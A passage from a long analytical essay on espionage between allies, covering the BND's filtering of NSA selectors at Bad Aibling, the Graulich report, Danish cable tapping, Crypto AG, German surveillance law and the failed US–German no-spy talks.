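DAFIS had three stages. The first removed anything recognisably German, such as telephone numbers with the country code 49 and email addresses ending in .de. The second compared the selectors with a list of foreign numbers and addresses that the BND knew Germans were using. Nobody searched for these systematically, so the list grew only when staff happened to come across one.

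The third stage was supposed to protect "German interests", but the BND had no definition of the term and no instructions for applying it. Experienced employees noticed that some material should not go to a foreign service and built up a list of words to block.

The filters followed the BND's interpretation of German law. Article 10 of the constitution protects the privacy of telecommunications, and the BND applied it only to Germans and people in Germany. A French minister writing from a French government address was not protected, and for years DAFIS would not have blocked a selector for that address.

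The agreement with the NSA should have protected the minister, but Graulich found that staff had no consistent knowledge of its text. As far as anyone at the BND could remember, the Americans had proposed the clause restricting European targets.

### The warnings about EADS and Eurocopter

The NSA began sending telephone selectors, with short notes attached, in April 2005. By the end of that year, the notes had led a BND employee at Bad Aibling to notice selectors that belonged to the aerospace group EADS and its helicopter subsidiary Eurocopter. There were 74 numbers, 52 for EADS and 22 for Eurocopter, all outside Germany.

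EADS had its headquarters in the Netherlands and Eurocopter in France, so German law did not clearly cover them, although both had large German operations. The BND accepted that their German subsidiaries had constitutional protection, but not for telephones abroad. It blocked the numbers in January 2006 because it thought they conflicted with German interests, and then added both company names to the third filter.

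It is unclear whether the NSA had received anything by then. Graulich writes that the BND took the numbers out of use, which implies they had been in use. A BND official later told the Bundestag's committee of inquiry that the numbers had still been pending. The BND had no files from which Graulich could reconstruct the episode.

Ernst Uhrlau, a former BND president, testified that when his service asked the NSA about European targets, the Americans apologised and said it would not happen again. But 47 of the EADS and Eurocopter numbers also appear on the BND's later list of rejected selectors. The BND's signals intelligence department thinks the NSA probably submitted them a second time. If so, either the NSA went back on its assurance or the analysts who chose the selectors never heard about it.

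There were other warnings. In 2007 BND staff rejected about 400 telephone numbers, some belonging to government offices and companies. The following year a BND official told the Chancellery that the NSA seemed to be pursuing its own interests in Europe. Graulich thinks the quantities were too small for employees to recognise a systematic breach of the agreement. That may be true of the staff at the station, but it is a weaker excuse for their superiors, who knew that only the NSA's good faith protected other Europeans.

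### The searches of August 2013

The BND seriously examined the NSA's selectors only after the first articles based on Edward Snowden's documents appeared. In August 2013 a manager asked a technical specialist, known to the inquiry as Dr T., to check the internet selectors. He found about 2,000 politically sensitive email addresses. The surviving version of his list contains 1,826 addresses, 1,619 of which belonged to government bodies in EU countries.

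A second employee at Bad Aibling separately searched the NSA's selectors for fragments typical of government addresses, such as "gov", "diplo" and "bundesamt". (Some newspapers later mistook these fragments for the NSA's own search terms.) He found more than 10,000 email selectors in 18 EU member states, none of them German. His superior told him to "delete" them, which in practice meant marking them as rejected.

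The manager who had ordered the first search did not report the result to the BND's president or the Chancellery, considering it not important enough. The head of signals intelligence testified that he did not learn of either search until March 2015. By then the 10,000 selectors no longer existed as a separate list, and only a one-page summary by country remained.

### What Graulich found

The committee of inquiry wanted to see the selectors. The government refused, citing its secrecy obligations to the United States, and the two sides agreed that an independent reader, Graulich, would examine them instead. He spent nearly four months on the lists in the summer and autumn of 2015, working in the BND's new building in Berlin. A BND lawyer and an engineer helped him, and the BND's signals intelligence department sorted the selectors into categories. He checked the department's work and sometimes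 disagreed with it. Still, the service under investigation did much of the analysis, and opposition members kept demanding access to the lists.

The main list contained 39,082 rejected selectors from 2005 to 2015. This is not the number of people or offices affected, because a computer can encode one email address in up to about 20 ways, and each version counts as a separate selector. The table gives both figures for the internet selectors. Some selectors belong to several categories, so the rows do not add up to the total.

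| Whose selectors | Internet selectors | Addresses or accounts behind them | Telephone selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies in EU states | 22,024 | 2,195 | 206 |
| EU institutions | 887 | 116 | 5 |
| People and firms in Germany | 4,971 | 192 | 54 |
| Germans outside the EU and the Five Eyes | 3,269 | 355 | 354 |
| Other people and firms in EU states | 321 | 29 | 119 |
| Blocked for "German interests" | 1,185 | 124 | 162 |
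| No identifiable category | 4,593 | 371 | 2,132 |

Most of the companies are in the row for "German interests". Of the 124 email addresses there, 122 belonged to companies, and so did most of the telephone selectors that the BND could identify. Other rows also include companies, often the same ones, so adding up the figures would count some companies more than once. Companies were clearly a small minority compared with government offices.

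The list of rejected selectors shows little about the NSA's targets as a whole. *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015), a post on the specialist blog Electrospaces, reports that the NSA supplied about 690,000 telephone numbers and 7.8 million internet selectors up to 2013, so the rejected ones were about half a percent of the total. The list also omits any company that the filters missed.

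The term "rejected" is also misleading, because the BND used many of these selectors before rejecting them. Graulich writes in his summary that most of the selectors he examined had never been active. This is hard to reconcile with figures that Electrospaces takes from the same report. Of the selectors for European governments, 12 percent had been active for up to 100 days and 87 percent for longer. Selectors for European governments make up more than half of the list, so most of the list must have been in use at some point.

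The filters worked much better for Germans, but about 250 selectors aimed at them were active for a time, and nobody knows whether these produced any intercepts. There were no selectors for German ministers or members of the Bundestag, although the NSA would have had little reason to reveal to the BND that it was interested in the German government.

Graulich called the NSA's conduct a serious breach of the 2002 agreement. The agency had submitted the addresses of entire office staffs of European governments, which the agreement did not allow under any interpretation. In his view, the Americans had used the joint project as cover for spying on EU countries and had put Germany's standing with its neighbours at risk.

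### Was it economic espionage?

Graulich reached no verdict on whether the company selectors, as a group, were economic espionage. He argued that an intelligence service can be interested in a company for several reasons, and that it is impossible to tell from a selector which one applies. Some of the companies built tunnels or hardened structures, which have both civilian and military uses. He found no indication of the NSA's intentions.

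He could not have learned much more from the material he had. NSA analysts recorded a reason for each internet selector, but the two services used different database systems and the BND could not read the American entries. The BND had accepted millions of selectors without knowing the reasons for them. In May 2015 it stopped using NSA internet selectors until the Americans supplied reasons.

German press reports offered one innocent explanation for why an Airbus employee's address was among the probable targets. The employee handled applications for arms export licences, and an agency looking for illegal arms sales would want to read that person's email. A rival arms maker would want to read it too, because a licence application shows who is buying what.

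Bad Aibling mainly listened to satellite links from places such as Afghanistan, the Middle East and Africa. An email from Paris to Munich would normally travel by cable, so the station would miss it even if a selector for it was active. A call from a European salesman to a customer in a country that relied on satellites was much more exposed. The station could therefore follow an export deal reasonably well, but it was poorly suited to stealing an aircraft design.

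EADS was a target, and the NSA was the intended recipient of the information. As with the NSA's other documents, nothing published shows that an American competitor received any of it.

### The BND's own targets

Germany also spied on its allies. In October 2013, after Chancellor Angela Merkel had complained about American surveillance of her telephone, the BND's president ordered his staff to deactivate the service's own selectors for EU and NATO partners, which affected some 3,300 targets. The government kept the operation quiet for almost two years.

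The Bundestag's permanent oversight panel then investigated. According to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND*, the targets included the French foreign minister Laurent Fabius, the interior ministries of Poland, Austria and Denmark, the FBI, and embassies of many European countries. They also included companies, such as the American arms maker Lockheed. The panel found that the BND had gone beyond the tasks the government had set for it, and at least three officials lost their posts.

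Leaked lists later revealed BND targets from some earlier years. In 2017 the magazine Der Spiegel reported on nearly 4,000 search terms that the BND used between 1998 and 2006 for American targets, including the White House, the Treasury and Lockheed Martin. A year later the Austrian newspaper Der Standard and the magazine profil described about 2,000 targets in Austria from 1999 to 2006. The list included government offices and international organisations in Vienna, as well as banks and industrial companies.

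The BND's lists, like the NSA's, do not show what the service heard or who read the results. A government could have purely military reasons to monitor an arms maker such as Lockheed. Graulich read German law as allowing the BND to collect information relevant to foreign trade but not to serve companies' commercial interests. No published case shows the BND giving an ally's commercial secrets to a German company.

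The BND's labels for its selectors suggest that some of the collection was economic in a broader sense. Der Spiegel reported in 2016 that each selector carried a code for its subject, and that one code stood for agricultural policy. The labels also listed partner services that were not to see the results, with cover names for the United States and Denmark, so the BND was keeping secrets from the same partners with which it shared collection.

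### Cables in Denmark

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service (FE) tapped internet cables passing through Denmark, stored the traffic in a data centre near Copenhagen and let the NSA search it with selectors. According to Danish press reports, the cooperation dates from the 1990s. The arrangement was supposed to exclude Danish citizens and companies.

In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR, together with German, French, Swedish and Norwegian media, described an internal FE investigation, code-named Dunhammer, in which a small group examined how the NSA was using the system. The group reportedly found that between 2012 and 2014 the NSA had searched for the telephone numbers of senior politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. The politicians included Merkel, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who later became Germany's president, and Peer Steinbrück, who ran against Merkel in 2013.

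An earlier DR report, from November 2020, is more relevant to economic espionage. DR reported that the NSA had also searched for information on Denmark's foreign and finance ministries and on three arms makers: the Danish company Terma, Sweden's Saab and the European consortium Eurofighter. Denmark was choosing a new fighter at the time of the searches. Saab's Gripen and the Eurofighter were early candidates, but in 2016 the government chose the F-35, made by the American company Lockheed Martin.

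If DR's account is right, the searches covered both the customer and two European competitors of an American bidder. The protection for Danes would also have failed, since Terma is a Danish company. The most useful secret was probably the Danish finance ministry's method of calculating the cost of each aircraft, rather than anything held at Saab, because a bidder that knew the method could see where its own offer was weak.

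But nobody has reported that Lockheed Martin received any of the information. The US government runs the F-35 programme and deals with foreign buyers, so American officials could have used the information without giving it to the company. The F-35 may also have won without help, since the Danish evaluation ranked it first in every category. American counterintelligence would have had a separate reason to watch Terma, because it makes parts for the aircraft.

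The evidence in the Danish case is weaker than in the German one. Several news organisations checked the story about the politicians, so it is unlikely to have been invented, but DR relied on unnamed sources and FE's internal report remains secret.

The published Danish findings do not show whether the NSA searched for information on Saab or Eurofighter. In August 2020 the body that oversees the intelligence services accused FE of withholding important information from it, and the government suspended FE's head, Lars Findsen. In December 2021 a commission led by a judge found no basis for criticising FE, but most of its report is classified.

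### Crypto AG

Selectors are of little use if the target encrypts its messages well. The BND helped the CIA with this problem for more than two decades by secretly owning a company that sold encryption machines.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines mainly to governments that trusted Swiss neutrality. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought it through a front for about $5.75 million. The company then sold many customers machines whose encryption was weaker than it appeared, so that the two services could read their messages. The services also shared the company's profits.

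The operation is one of the best documented against allies. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed it in February 2020, after obtaining an internal CIA history and a German account of it. In November a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the central points and found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company.

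The customers included Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all members of NATO by the early 1980s. The documents describe arguments between the Americans, who wanted to give almost everyone weak machines, and the Germans, who were uneasy about treating allies this way. The BND nevertheless remained an owner until 1993, when it sold its share to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA kept the company until 2018.

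Diplomatic messages contain negotiating positions on trade and arms purchases, so the operation must have produced some economic intelligence. No published evidence shows that either service used that intelligence to help a company. Published accounts do show that the BND objected to spying on allies but continued to share the proceeds.

### German law after the affair

Before 2016, no statute specifically regulated the BND's interception of foreigners' communications abroad. Graulich addressed this gap by comparing the joint system to a carrier that transports someone else's content. He argued that no one's rights under German law were violated while only computers handled the messages, and that a violation occurred only when NSA employees in the United States read messages involving Germans. He acknowledged that scholars disagreed about how far the constitution applied abroad and that the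 Constitutional Court had not decided the question.

A December 2016 law explicitly permitted the BND to carry out such interception and set conditions for targeting EU institutions, member governments and EU citizens. It also prohibited interception to gain competitive advantages, which it called economic espionage. Like the American ban, this prohibition does not cover recruited agents, but it is a statute, so a chancellor cannot revoke it alone.

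On 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the BND is bound by the constitution's protection of telecommunications even when it spies on foreigners abroad, a question Graulich had left open. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists had brought the case. The court accepted foreign surveillance and cooperation with partners in principle, but it required much stronger independent oversight and said the BND must check the selectors it runs for a partner. The carrier argument is hard to maintain after this ruling.

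The Bundestag passed a new law in 2021 that took effect in January 2022. It kept the ban on economic espionage and created an Independent Control Council, whose judges review important surveillance measures before they begin. The BND may still target EU governments in defined cases. Neighbouring states therefore have more protection than in 2005, but they have to trust German judges whose work they cannot see.

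The debate in 2026 has been about giving the BND more power. In August the cabinet backed a reform that, according to n-tv's *BND soll künftig auch im Ausland zuschlagen dürfen* (2026), would let the service disable computer systems abroad during a cyberattack and commit sabotage if Germany had to defend itself in a war. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Bundesregierung gibt Nachrichtendiensten Lizenz zum Stören* (2026) notes that German services have had very limited powers compared with British and French ones. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BND und Verfassungsschutz* reports that the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, presented the plan as an answer to espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks, while critics objected to a massive expansion of powers.

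These powers are meant for use against attackers and wartime enemies, so they do not directly affect the ban on economic espionage. In late September, an Economist article published in Spanish by Infobae as *Cómo las potencias medianas están replanteándose el espionaje* (2026) said Germany still hoped to give its spies wider authority.

The same article reports that European services are cooperating more closely than ever, partly because some allies no longer trust Washington. This would make it more important how services handle search terms from their partners. Before 2013, some of the BND's search terms already came from French intelligence, and the BND checked those only to see whether they targeted Germans.

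## Whether allies can agree not to spy on each other

The 2002 agreement on Bad Aibling limited what the NSA could look for through one German station. After Edward Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013, German politicians wanted a much broader no-spy agreement, in which the United States and Germany would promise not to spy on each other's governments, companies or territory.

The best argument for a no-spying agreement was about trust. In *Restoring damaged trust*, Missfelder (2014), then the German government's coordinator for relations with the United States, wrote that American spying hurt Germans more because they regarded America as a friend and not just a business partner. A spoken assurance does little to repair that trust, because an analyst choosing selectors has no reason to leave out a friendly ministry unless ordered to, and an inspector needs a written rule to check the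 analyst's work against.

Supporters can also argue that allies hardly need to spy on each other, because their ministers meet often and can ask. This is persuasive for much of foreign policy but less so for economic matters, because a government that may well tell an ally whether it plans to send troops somewhere will not reveal the lowest tariff it would accept or the price its arms maker is about to bid.

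### An offer from the NSA

On 5 August 2013 a German delegation that included the heads of the foreign and domestic intelligence services arrived in Washington to ask about Snowden's documents. It met James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, and Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA. Ronald Pofalla, Merkel's chief of staff, later told the committee of inquiry that the delegation had not gone there to seek a no-spy agreement. According to the Bundestag transcript, *Stenografisches Protokoll 57 I*, the delegates came straight from the airport to his office on their return and told him that the Americans had offered one.

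A memorandum to Pofalla of 7 August recorded that Alexander and Clapper accepted that German law must apply on German soil, and that Alexander was ready to promise this in an agreement between the NSA and the BND. But *The Americans Lied to Us* (Leyendecker and Mascolo, 2014) reports that Alexander always added that the White House would have to approve. It had not done so. DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015) cites a newspaper report that Merkel and her foreign minister had known since 7 August that the Obama administration had agreed only to review the idea.

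On 12 August 2013, six weeks before a federal election, Pofalla announced that "the American side" had offered a no-spy agreement. He did not mention the need for White House approval. DW's *US offers 'no-spy' agreement* (2013) quotes him as saying that the Americans could never have made this offer if they were not already obeying German law. That does not follow, because a government can also offer to stop something it is doing.

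Pofalla also cited a written assurance that the NSA did nothing to harm German interests, and took it to mean that the agency obeyed German law. Hamacher and Haase rightly call this a non sequitur in *Keine Anhaltspunkte für eine flächendeckende Überwachung*. By the following day at the latest, BND staff knew that the NSA had supplied thousands of selectors in breach of the 2002 agreement, according to *Gemeinsames Sondervotum der Fraktionen DIE LINKE. und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2017), the opposition parties' dissent from the inquiry's findings.

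The interior minister then predicted that the two countries would sign before the election. An American diplomat wrote to Christoph Heusgen, Merkel's foreign policy adviser, urging the Germans to keep the public debate under control. Part of the trouble was that people were describing different agreements:

| When | Who | What the agreement would say |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | German officials, on what the Americans had promised orally | No mutual espionage, no economic spying, no breaches of national law |
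| 14 August 2013 | Steffen Seibert, Merkel's spokesman | The two countries do not spy on each other or break each other's laws |
| 24 October 2013 | Pofalla | Rules for cooperation between the services, including a ban on mutual spying |
| December 2013 | The Bundestag's oversight panel | The BND and the NSA do nothing that the two countries' laws forbid |
| January 2014 | Karen Donfried, a White House official | Not a no-spy agreement |

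A promise to obey German law is not quite the same as a no-spy agreement, although Pofalla told the inquiry that it was. Such a promise would rule out a listening post in the American embassy in Berlin, but the NSA could still intercept a German minister's call by tapping a cable in another country. Only the August 2013 version mentions economic spying, so protecting companies was probably not the Germans' main concern, although a general ban would have covered them.

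### The chancellor's telephone

In October 2013 the magazine Der Spiegel showed the German government what looked like an NSA targeting record with Chancellor Merkel's name and mobile number. Germany's services found it plausible, and Merkel complained to President Obama. The White House said that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not monitor them. The next day, Pofalla (2013), in *Pressestatement von Kanzleramtsminister Ronald Pofalla nach der Sitzung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums*, pointed out that this denial did not cover the past.

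The Intercept (2014) described a 2009 NSA document indicating that Merkel was in the agency's database of individual targets. But in 2015 Pofalla testified that he still did not consider the tapping proved. Experts had told him it was unusual for such a record to contain the target's real name and number, and the federal prosecutor had just closed his investigation for lack of proof. The opposition parties replied that Obama would also have denied past tapping if none had happened.

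The United States probably did tap Merkel's telephone. The White House had every reason to issue a full denial and did not, which comes close to an official admission. The tapping probably also produced economic intelligence. In July 2015 WikiLeaks published an NSA report on a 2011 conversation in which Merkel discussed the Greek debt crisis, although the report does not identify the telephone she was using. The American government could use such information itself, and nothing suggests that it reached a company.

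Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable, although the BND was spying on allied governments too. Her government said publicly that it expected a no-spy agreement, which made it harder to accept anything less.

### How the talks ended

On 30 October Heusgen and a colleague met Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, in Washington. She refused to sign anything binding under international law. Pofalla understood that she did not expect Congress to approve a treaty. The two sides instead planned a confidential agreement between the BND and the NSA, and a public political declaration.

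The Americans sent back their own draft in late November. In a video conference on 27 November, the White House objected that the German text could set an international precedent. Pofalla was still optimistic on 8 December, nine days before he left office, when he wrote on a memorandum that Germany should get "both (!)" agreements.

Donfried wrote on 8 January 2014 that there would not be a no-spy agreement and that everyone on the American side had said so all along. Within a week, Leyendecker and Mascolo quoted a senior German official as saying that the Americans had lied. The president of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had reportedly told colleagues he would rather have no agreement than the one under discussion.

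Each government blamed the other for the collapse. In a May 2014 New York Times report, reposted by Artepolítica, American officials said they had been ready to sign an intelligence cooperation agreement, but that the Germans "pulled the plug" in January because it did not ban spying. Seibert said the idea had come from the Americans, who were no longer pursuing it. The two accounts of how the talks ended are compatible, because Berlin insisted on a ban that the White House would not sign.

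The talks on a no-spy agreement were over by the time Merkel visited Washington on 2 May 2014. Obama said at their press conference that it was "not quite accurate" to say his government had offered an agreement and then withdrawn it, according to the Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/12850*. The two countries began a "cyber dialogue" in June, which *Cyber talk* (Knigge, 2014) called a face-saving gesture. Two weeks later Germany told the CIA's station chief in Berlin to leave.

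In May 2015 the Süddeutsche Zeitung published e-mails between Heusgen and Donfried. An article preserved by News Sniffer concluded that the effort to agree on rules had been "largely a sham". The German government replied that it had spoken to the best of its knowledge.

"Sham" is too strong a word for the negotiations themselves. If Pofalla's dates are right, the Americans spent weeks on a draft, and their worry about a precedent makes little sense unless the German text contained a real restriction. The opposition parties therefore exaggerate when they write that a no-spy agreement was never a topic of the talks. But Pofalla's announcement was misleading. He presented a proposal from the head of the NSA, who could not approve it, as an offer from "the American side", while his government wanted the subject out of the election campaign.

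### Why the Americans refused

Rice told Heusgen that if Germany got a no-spy agreement, every other major European ally would soon demand one, as would Japan and South Korea. Pofalla had made such demands more likely by announcing that the agreement could set a standard for Western intelligence services. Die Linke and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen argue that any offer was no longer viable once he had said this publicly.

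She was probably right about the other allies. But their demands would be a problem only if the United States wanted to continue spying on them, so the argument amounts to saying that a ban would sacrifice more intelligence than it seemed. Obama was willing to make a smaller promise to many countries at once. In January 2014 he said that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security reason. This promise was unilateral, had a large exception, and did not protect ministries or companies.

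A no-spy agreement would also have been very hard to check. In *Questions will remain* (Pöhle, 2014), Missfelder admitted that Germany would need to be certain the Americans were keeping it, but he did not say how it could be. The United States had refused to let German experts see the top floor of its embassy, where they suspected a listening post. Even at Bad Aibling, where the NSA's selectors were in the BND's own database, the Germans took eight years to search them properly.

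The understanding that the CIA and the French service reportedly reached in January 1990 suggests how an agreement not to spy might have turned out. If it existed in the form the French described, it lasted about two years, because by 1992 the CIA was cultivating Henri Plagnol.

Weak verification is a reason to doubt that an agreement would have changed much, but it does not explain why the talks failed. The Germans wanted to sign anyway, and the Americans do not raise the issue in any of the published accounts.

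The difference in capability probably mattered more, although officials did not say so openly. The BND had recorded at least one call by Hillary Clinton when she was secretary of state, but it had nothing like the NSA's global network. A ban on mutual spying would therefore have required the United States to give up far more intelligence than Germany.

Germany could have threatened to stop cooperating, but it needed American intelligence too much. Pofalla told the inquiry that Germany could not handle terrorism with its own services alone. A senior American intelligence official told the New York Times that Germany made "huge use" of what the United States provided.

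The United States also depended on Germany. Pofalla thought that Alexander had made his offer partly because the BND helped to protect American soldiers in Afghanistan. He said that their number had been as high as 140,000 but was far smaller by 2015. If he was right, Germany was losing its best bargaining chip during the talks.

DW's *No-spy agreement fails* (2014) reports that German politicians proposed protecting themselves in other ways, by keeping German internet traffic away from American servers and spending more on the country's information security office. Germany could take these measures without American consent, but they would not stop an employee recruited as a spy.

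### What the Five Eyes have promised

Many Germans wanted the treatment they believed Britain had. Rice told Heusgen that the United States did not have a no-spy agreement even with the other Five Eyes members, and the BND's president confirmed this to the inquiry. In May 2014 Obama said, more carefully, that there was no "blanket" agreement with any country, which leaves room for partial ones.

The founding text is the British–American agreement on communications intelligence of March 1946, which both governments have published. It provides for sharing intelligence about "foreign" communications, and its definition of a foreign country excludes the United States, the British Commonwealth and the British Empire. The joint work therefore does not cover the partners' own communications, but the agreement contains no outright ban on a partner intercepting them on its own.

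According to a draft NSA directive from 2005, which Snowden leaked and the Guardian published, the agreement had evolved to include a common understanding that the two governments would not target each other's citizens. But each reserved the right to do so when its national interest required it. The draft would even have let the NSA target a partner's citizens after that partner had refused to take part, if the agency's head of signals intelligence approved.

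A draft does not prove that the NSA adopted these rules or used the exception, but this one fits the American statements and suggests that the famous exception is a custom that members can set aside. The custom seems to hold fairly well because, as Baker argues, the members run a joint system and would all suffer if it broke down. Germany was not part of that system, yet it asked for a firmer written promise than Britain had.

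### The pledges of 2015

The United States found a much narrower promise easier to obtain, even from a rival. On 25 September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give its companies a competitive advantage. In November G20 leaders adopted almost the same wording for all countries. The pledge also applies between allies, since the G20 includes France, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea, though not Israel.

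The Chinese promise seems to have had some effect, at least for a while. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the promise. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. Germany could not make a comparable threat against the United States.

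The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers who allegedly worked with China's Ministry of State Security and stole from companies in at least a dozen countries. Britain said the campaign broke China's commitments to it and to the G20. Baker has good grounds for thinking that the G20 pledge has no practical effect, at least on China. Nobody has really tested the pledge between allies. Even the 2018 American counterintelligence report, which briefly mentioned friendlier countries, did not accuse any of them of breaking it.

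Governments have good reason to prefer a ban that covers only commercial spying. The United States already had a rule against spying to help its companies, so the pledge did not require it to change its policy, and it could go on listening to allied ministers. A country that has given up commercial theft also need not worry that others will ask for the same pledge, because it wants as many of them as possible to give it up too.

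A ban on spying for one purpose is even harder to police than a ban on all spying. A microphone in a minister's office breaks a no-spy agreement whatever the listener wanted. To show a breach of the 2015 pledges, the victim has to prove why a foreign service took a company's secrets. The best proof would be that the secrets were passed to a competitor, which rarely comes to light. The pledges also cover only theft by computer or other communications technology, so the French recruits at IBM and the Israeli officers with their boxes of documents would not have broken them.

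National law could fill part of this gap. The judges who supervise Germany's BND can examine the reasons for an operation, which no foreign government will see, so an ally that trusts the judges does not have to do its own checking. France, by contrast, passed its second surveillance act of 2015, which allows interception to promote French economic interests, in the same month it joined the G20 pledge.

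## What happens when an ally is caught

Allies have made few enforceable promises not to spy on each other, so the consequences of getting caught are the main thing that might stop them. For governments, those consequences have usually been public criticism and a few months of strained relations. Harsher penalties have mostly fallen on individuals, such as the agent or someone accused of leaking.

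### Pollard's handlers

After Jonathan Pollard's arrest in 1985, Israel promised to help American investigators and to punish those responsible. Time's *Espionage Spying Between Friends* reports that an American delegation brought home only 163 of the thousands of documents he had taken. The investigators later complained that the Israeli officials they questioned had knowingly misled them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Seeks Way to Mend Rift With U.S. Over Spy Case*. Meanwhile Rafi Eitan, who had run the operation, became chairman of Israel Chemicals, a large state-owned company. In February 1987 Aviem Sella, Pollard's first contact, received command of Tel Nof, Israel's second-largest air base.

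Washington responded to Sella's appointment by cancelling a joint air force training course, barring American officers from Tel Nof and threatening to suspend cooperation with the Israeli air force. A grand jury also indicted Sella. He gave up command of the base on 29 March, about a month after his appointment. "America wants a head," he told an Israeli newspaper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Sees U.S.-Israeli Tensions Easing*.

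Pressure on an ally produced a quicker result here than in any other affair, probably because the Americans wanted one specific thing and said what they would withhold. But Sella's career continued, and within a week he was teaching at the college that prepares officers for top posts, according to Reuters' *Israeli in Pollard's Spy Case Named a Military Instructor* (1987). For decades he could not visit the United States without risking arrest. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, and the Israeli army then made him a brigadier general.

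ADST (2016), an oral history archive, interviewed American diplomats about the affair's effect on relations. Thomas Pickering, then ambassador to Israel, recalled that it slowed cooperation for a while and called it "one of those hiccups". Joseph Sullivan, who worked at the embassy, said Israel lost some collaboration until Washington decided that resuming most of it was in the American interest.

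Roger Harrison, another embassy official, remembered the scandal costing Israel much more. He said it ended a plan, promoted by Pickering, to raise American aid to Israel every year in line with inflation. He put the aid at $3.2 billion a year. American consumer prices rose by about 60 percent over the next 15 years, so the plan would have brought Israel very roughly $15 billion more over that period. That would be by far the largest penalty in any of these affairs. But Congress had not approved the plan, and Harrison acknowledged that foreign aid was unpopular at a time of large deficits, so it might have failed anyway.

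Samuel Lewis, Pickering's predecessor, pointed out that Israel gave its other agents a reason to doubt that it would protect them when it helped the Americans, even grudgingly, to convict its own agent, Pollard. He spent 30 years in prison, and three American presidents refused Israeli requests to release him.

### France and the United States, 1990–1995

The promise France made in January 1990, after the discovery of recruits at IBM, apparently did not last long. According to The Christian Science Monitor, American agents followed six Frenchmen across the United States in the spring of 1991. The men posed as engineers interested in protecting nuclear plants, but American officials said they were after information on stealth aircraft. France denied any involvement.

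In May 1991 American agents photographed the French consul in Houston going through rubbish outside the homes of technology executives. He said he was looking for something to fill a hole in his garden. Drozdiak describes a French commercial attaché who was caught doing much the same thing in Houston and by 1995 was a top aide to the interior minister. They were probably the same man, in which case being caught did his career little harm.

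When the French collection plan leaked in April 1993, Hughes Aircraft withdrew from the Paris air show. Its chairman, Michael Armstrong, called the CIA's warning "the last straw", according to Doyle. Hughes had recently lost a $260 million satellite contract to French competitors, so the plan was not its only grievance. The American embassy did not support a boycott and said that more than 200 American firms would be exhibiting, along with NASA. Missing the world's largest aviation show may have hurt Hughes more than it hurt France.

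France's response to the CIA's recruitment of officials was more forceful, though it began quietly. Dejevsky reports that the interior ministry summoned the American ambassador, Pamela Harriman, on 26 January 1995, asked in writing on 1 February for five Americans to leave, and gave her an ultimatum on 10 February. Le Monde made the dispute public on 22 February. American officials suspected that the interior minister, Charles Pasqua, wanted the publicity to help Prime Minister Balladur's presidential campaign. The public protest is therefore a poor guide to how much the spying itself bothered France.

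Within two weeks both governments were playing the affair down. But in October the Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA had suspended virtually all its operations in France, presumably including those against terrorists and arms dealers who met in Paris. Sources still could not say whether the work had resumed. They thought France might have told the German and Italian services what it knew. According to an American magazine, Germany asked the CIA to reduce its staff there.

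This account comes from unnamed officials, and the CIA's own headquarters ordered the suspension. It is still the best evidence that exposure can do real damage to an intelligence service. By spying on the French, the CIA had risked its access to everyone else who did business in Paris.

### Germany in 2014 and 2015

In the summer of 2014, Markus R., a BND employee, offered documents to the Russian consulate in Munich. German counterintelligence intercepted the correspondence and set a trap. His employers then learned that he had already been selling documents to the CIA.

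Early reports said he had spied for two years and earned 25,000 euros. *German triple agent sentenced to eight years* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that prosecutors later accused him of selling over 200 documents between 2008 and 2012 for at least 80,000 euros. He had also stolen a file with the real and cover names of thousands of German agents abroad. He said he had been bored, and that the CIA, unlike the BND, had given him a chance to prove himself. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison for treason and breach of official secrets.

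No company was involved. The arrest came a year after the first Snowden disclosures, and a second suspected spy was soon found at the defence ministry. On 10 July Germany asked the CIA's station chief to leave, and he flew out a week later. Gotkowska (2014), in *The consequences of the spy scandal in Germany*, notes that Berlin did not formally declare him persona non grata and said it was still ready to cooperate on intelligence. She calls the request unprecedented among NATO members, but France had made one in 1995. International Business Times also reports that Germany had earlier expelled a CIA officer for recruiting inside the government.

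In a poll that July, 69 percent of Germans said their trust in the alliance with the United States had declined. But Dempsey (2014) argued in *Germany's New Spying Scandal Fuels Anti-Americanism* that neither Chancellor Merkel nor President Obama could let the relationship get worse, because they needed each other on Ukraine, sanctions against Russia and a trade agreement.

The BND's partial halt to sharing in May 2015 was a stronger measure than the expulsion. The station at Bad Aibling stopped forwarding internet traffic to the NSA but continued to send faxes and telephone calls, according to DW's *BND stops internet monitoring for NSA* (2015). The NSA reportedly said it did not have time to justify its internet search terms as the BND wanted.

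Internet sharing resumed by January 2016, after a break of more than eight months. DW's *Germany, US restart joint spying service* (2016) reports speculation that the November attacks in Paris had contributed. The BND's president, Gerhard Schindler, had already told the Bundestag why a long break was unlikely: "We are dependent on the NSA, not the other way around." American officials were uneasy about what the German inquiry might reveal, and DW reported talk of the United States scaling back the partnership.

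Airbus filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown, citing "concrete suspicion of industrial espionage". Federal prosecutors said they would look into the accusations but have not announced any charges. In 2017 they closed a separate inquiry into mass surveillance, saying that Snowden's documents showed the NSA's techniques and capabilities but gave no concrete evidence of spying in or against Germany (The Local, *Prosecutors drop probe into NSA spying on Germans, citing 'lack of evidence'*, 2017). Airbus would struggle to meet that standard with search terms alone.

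### Eavesdropping and submarines

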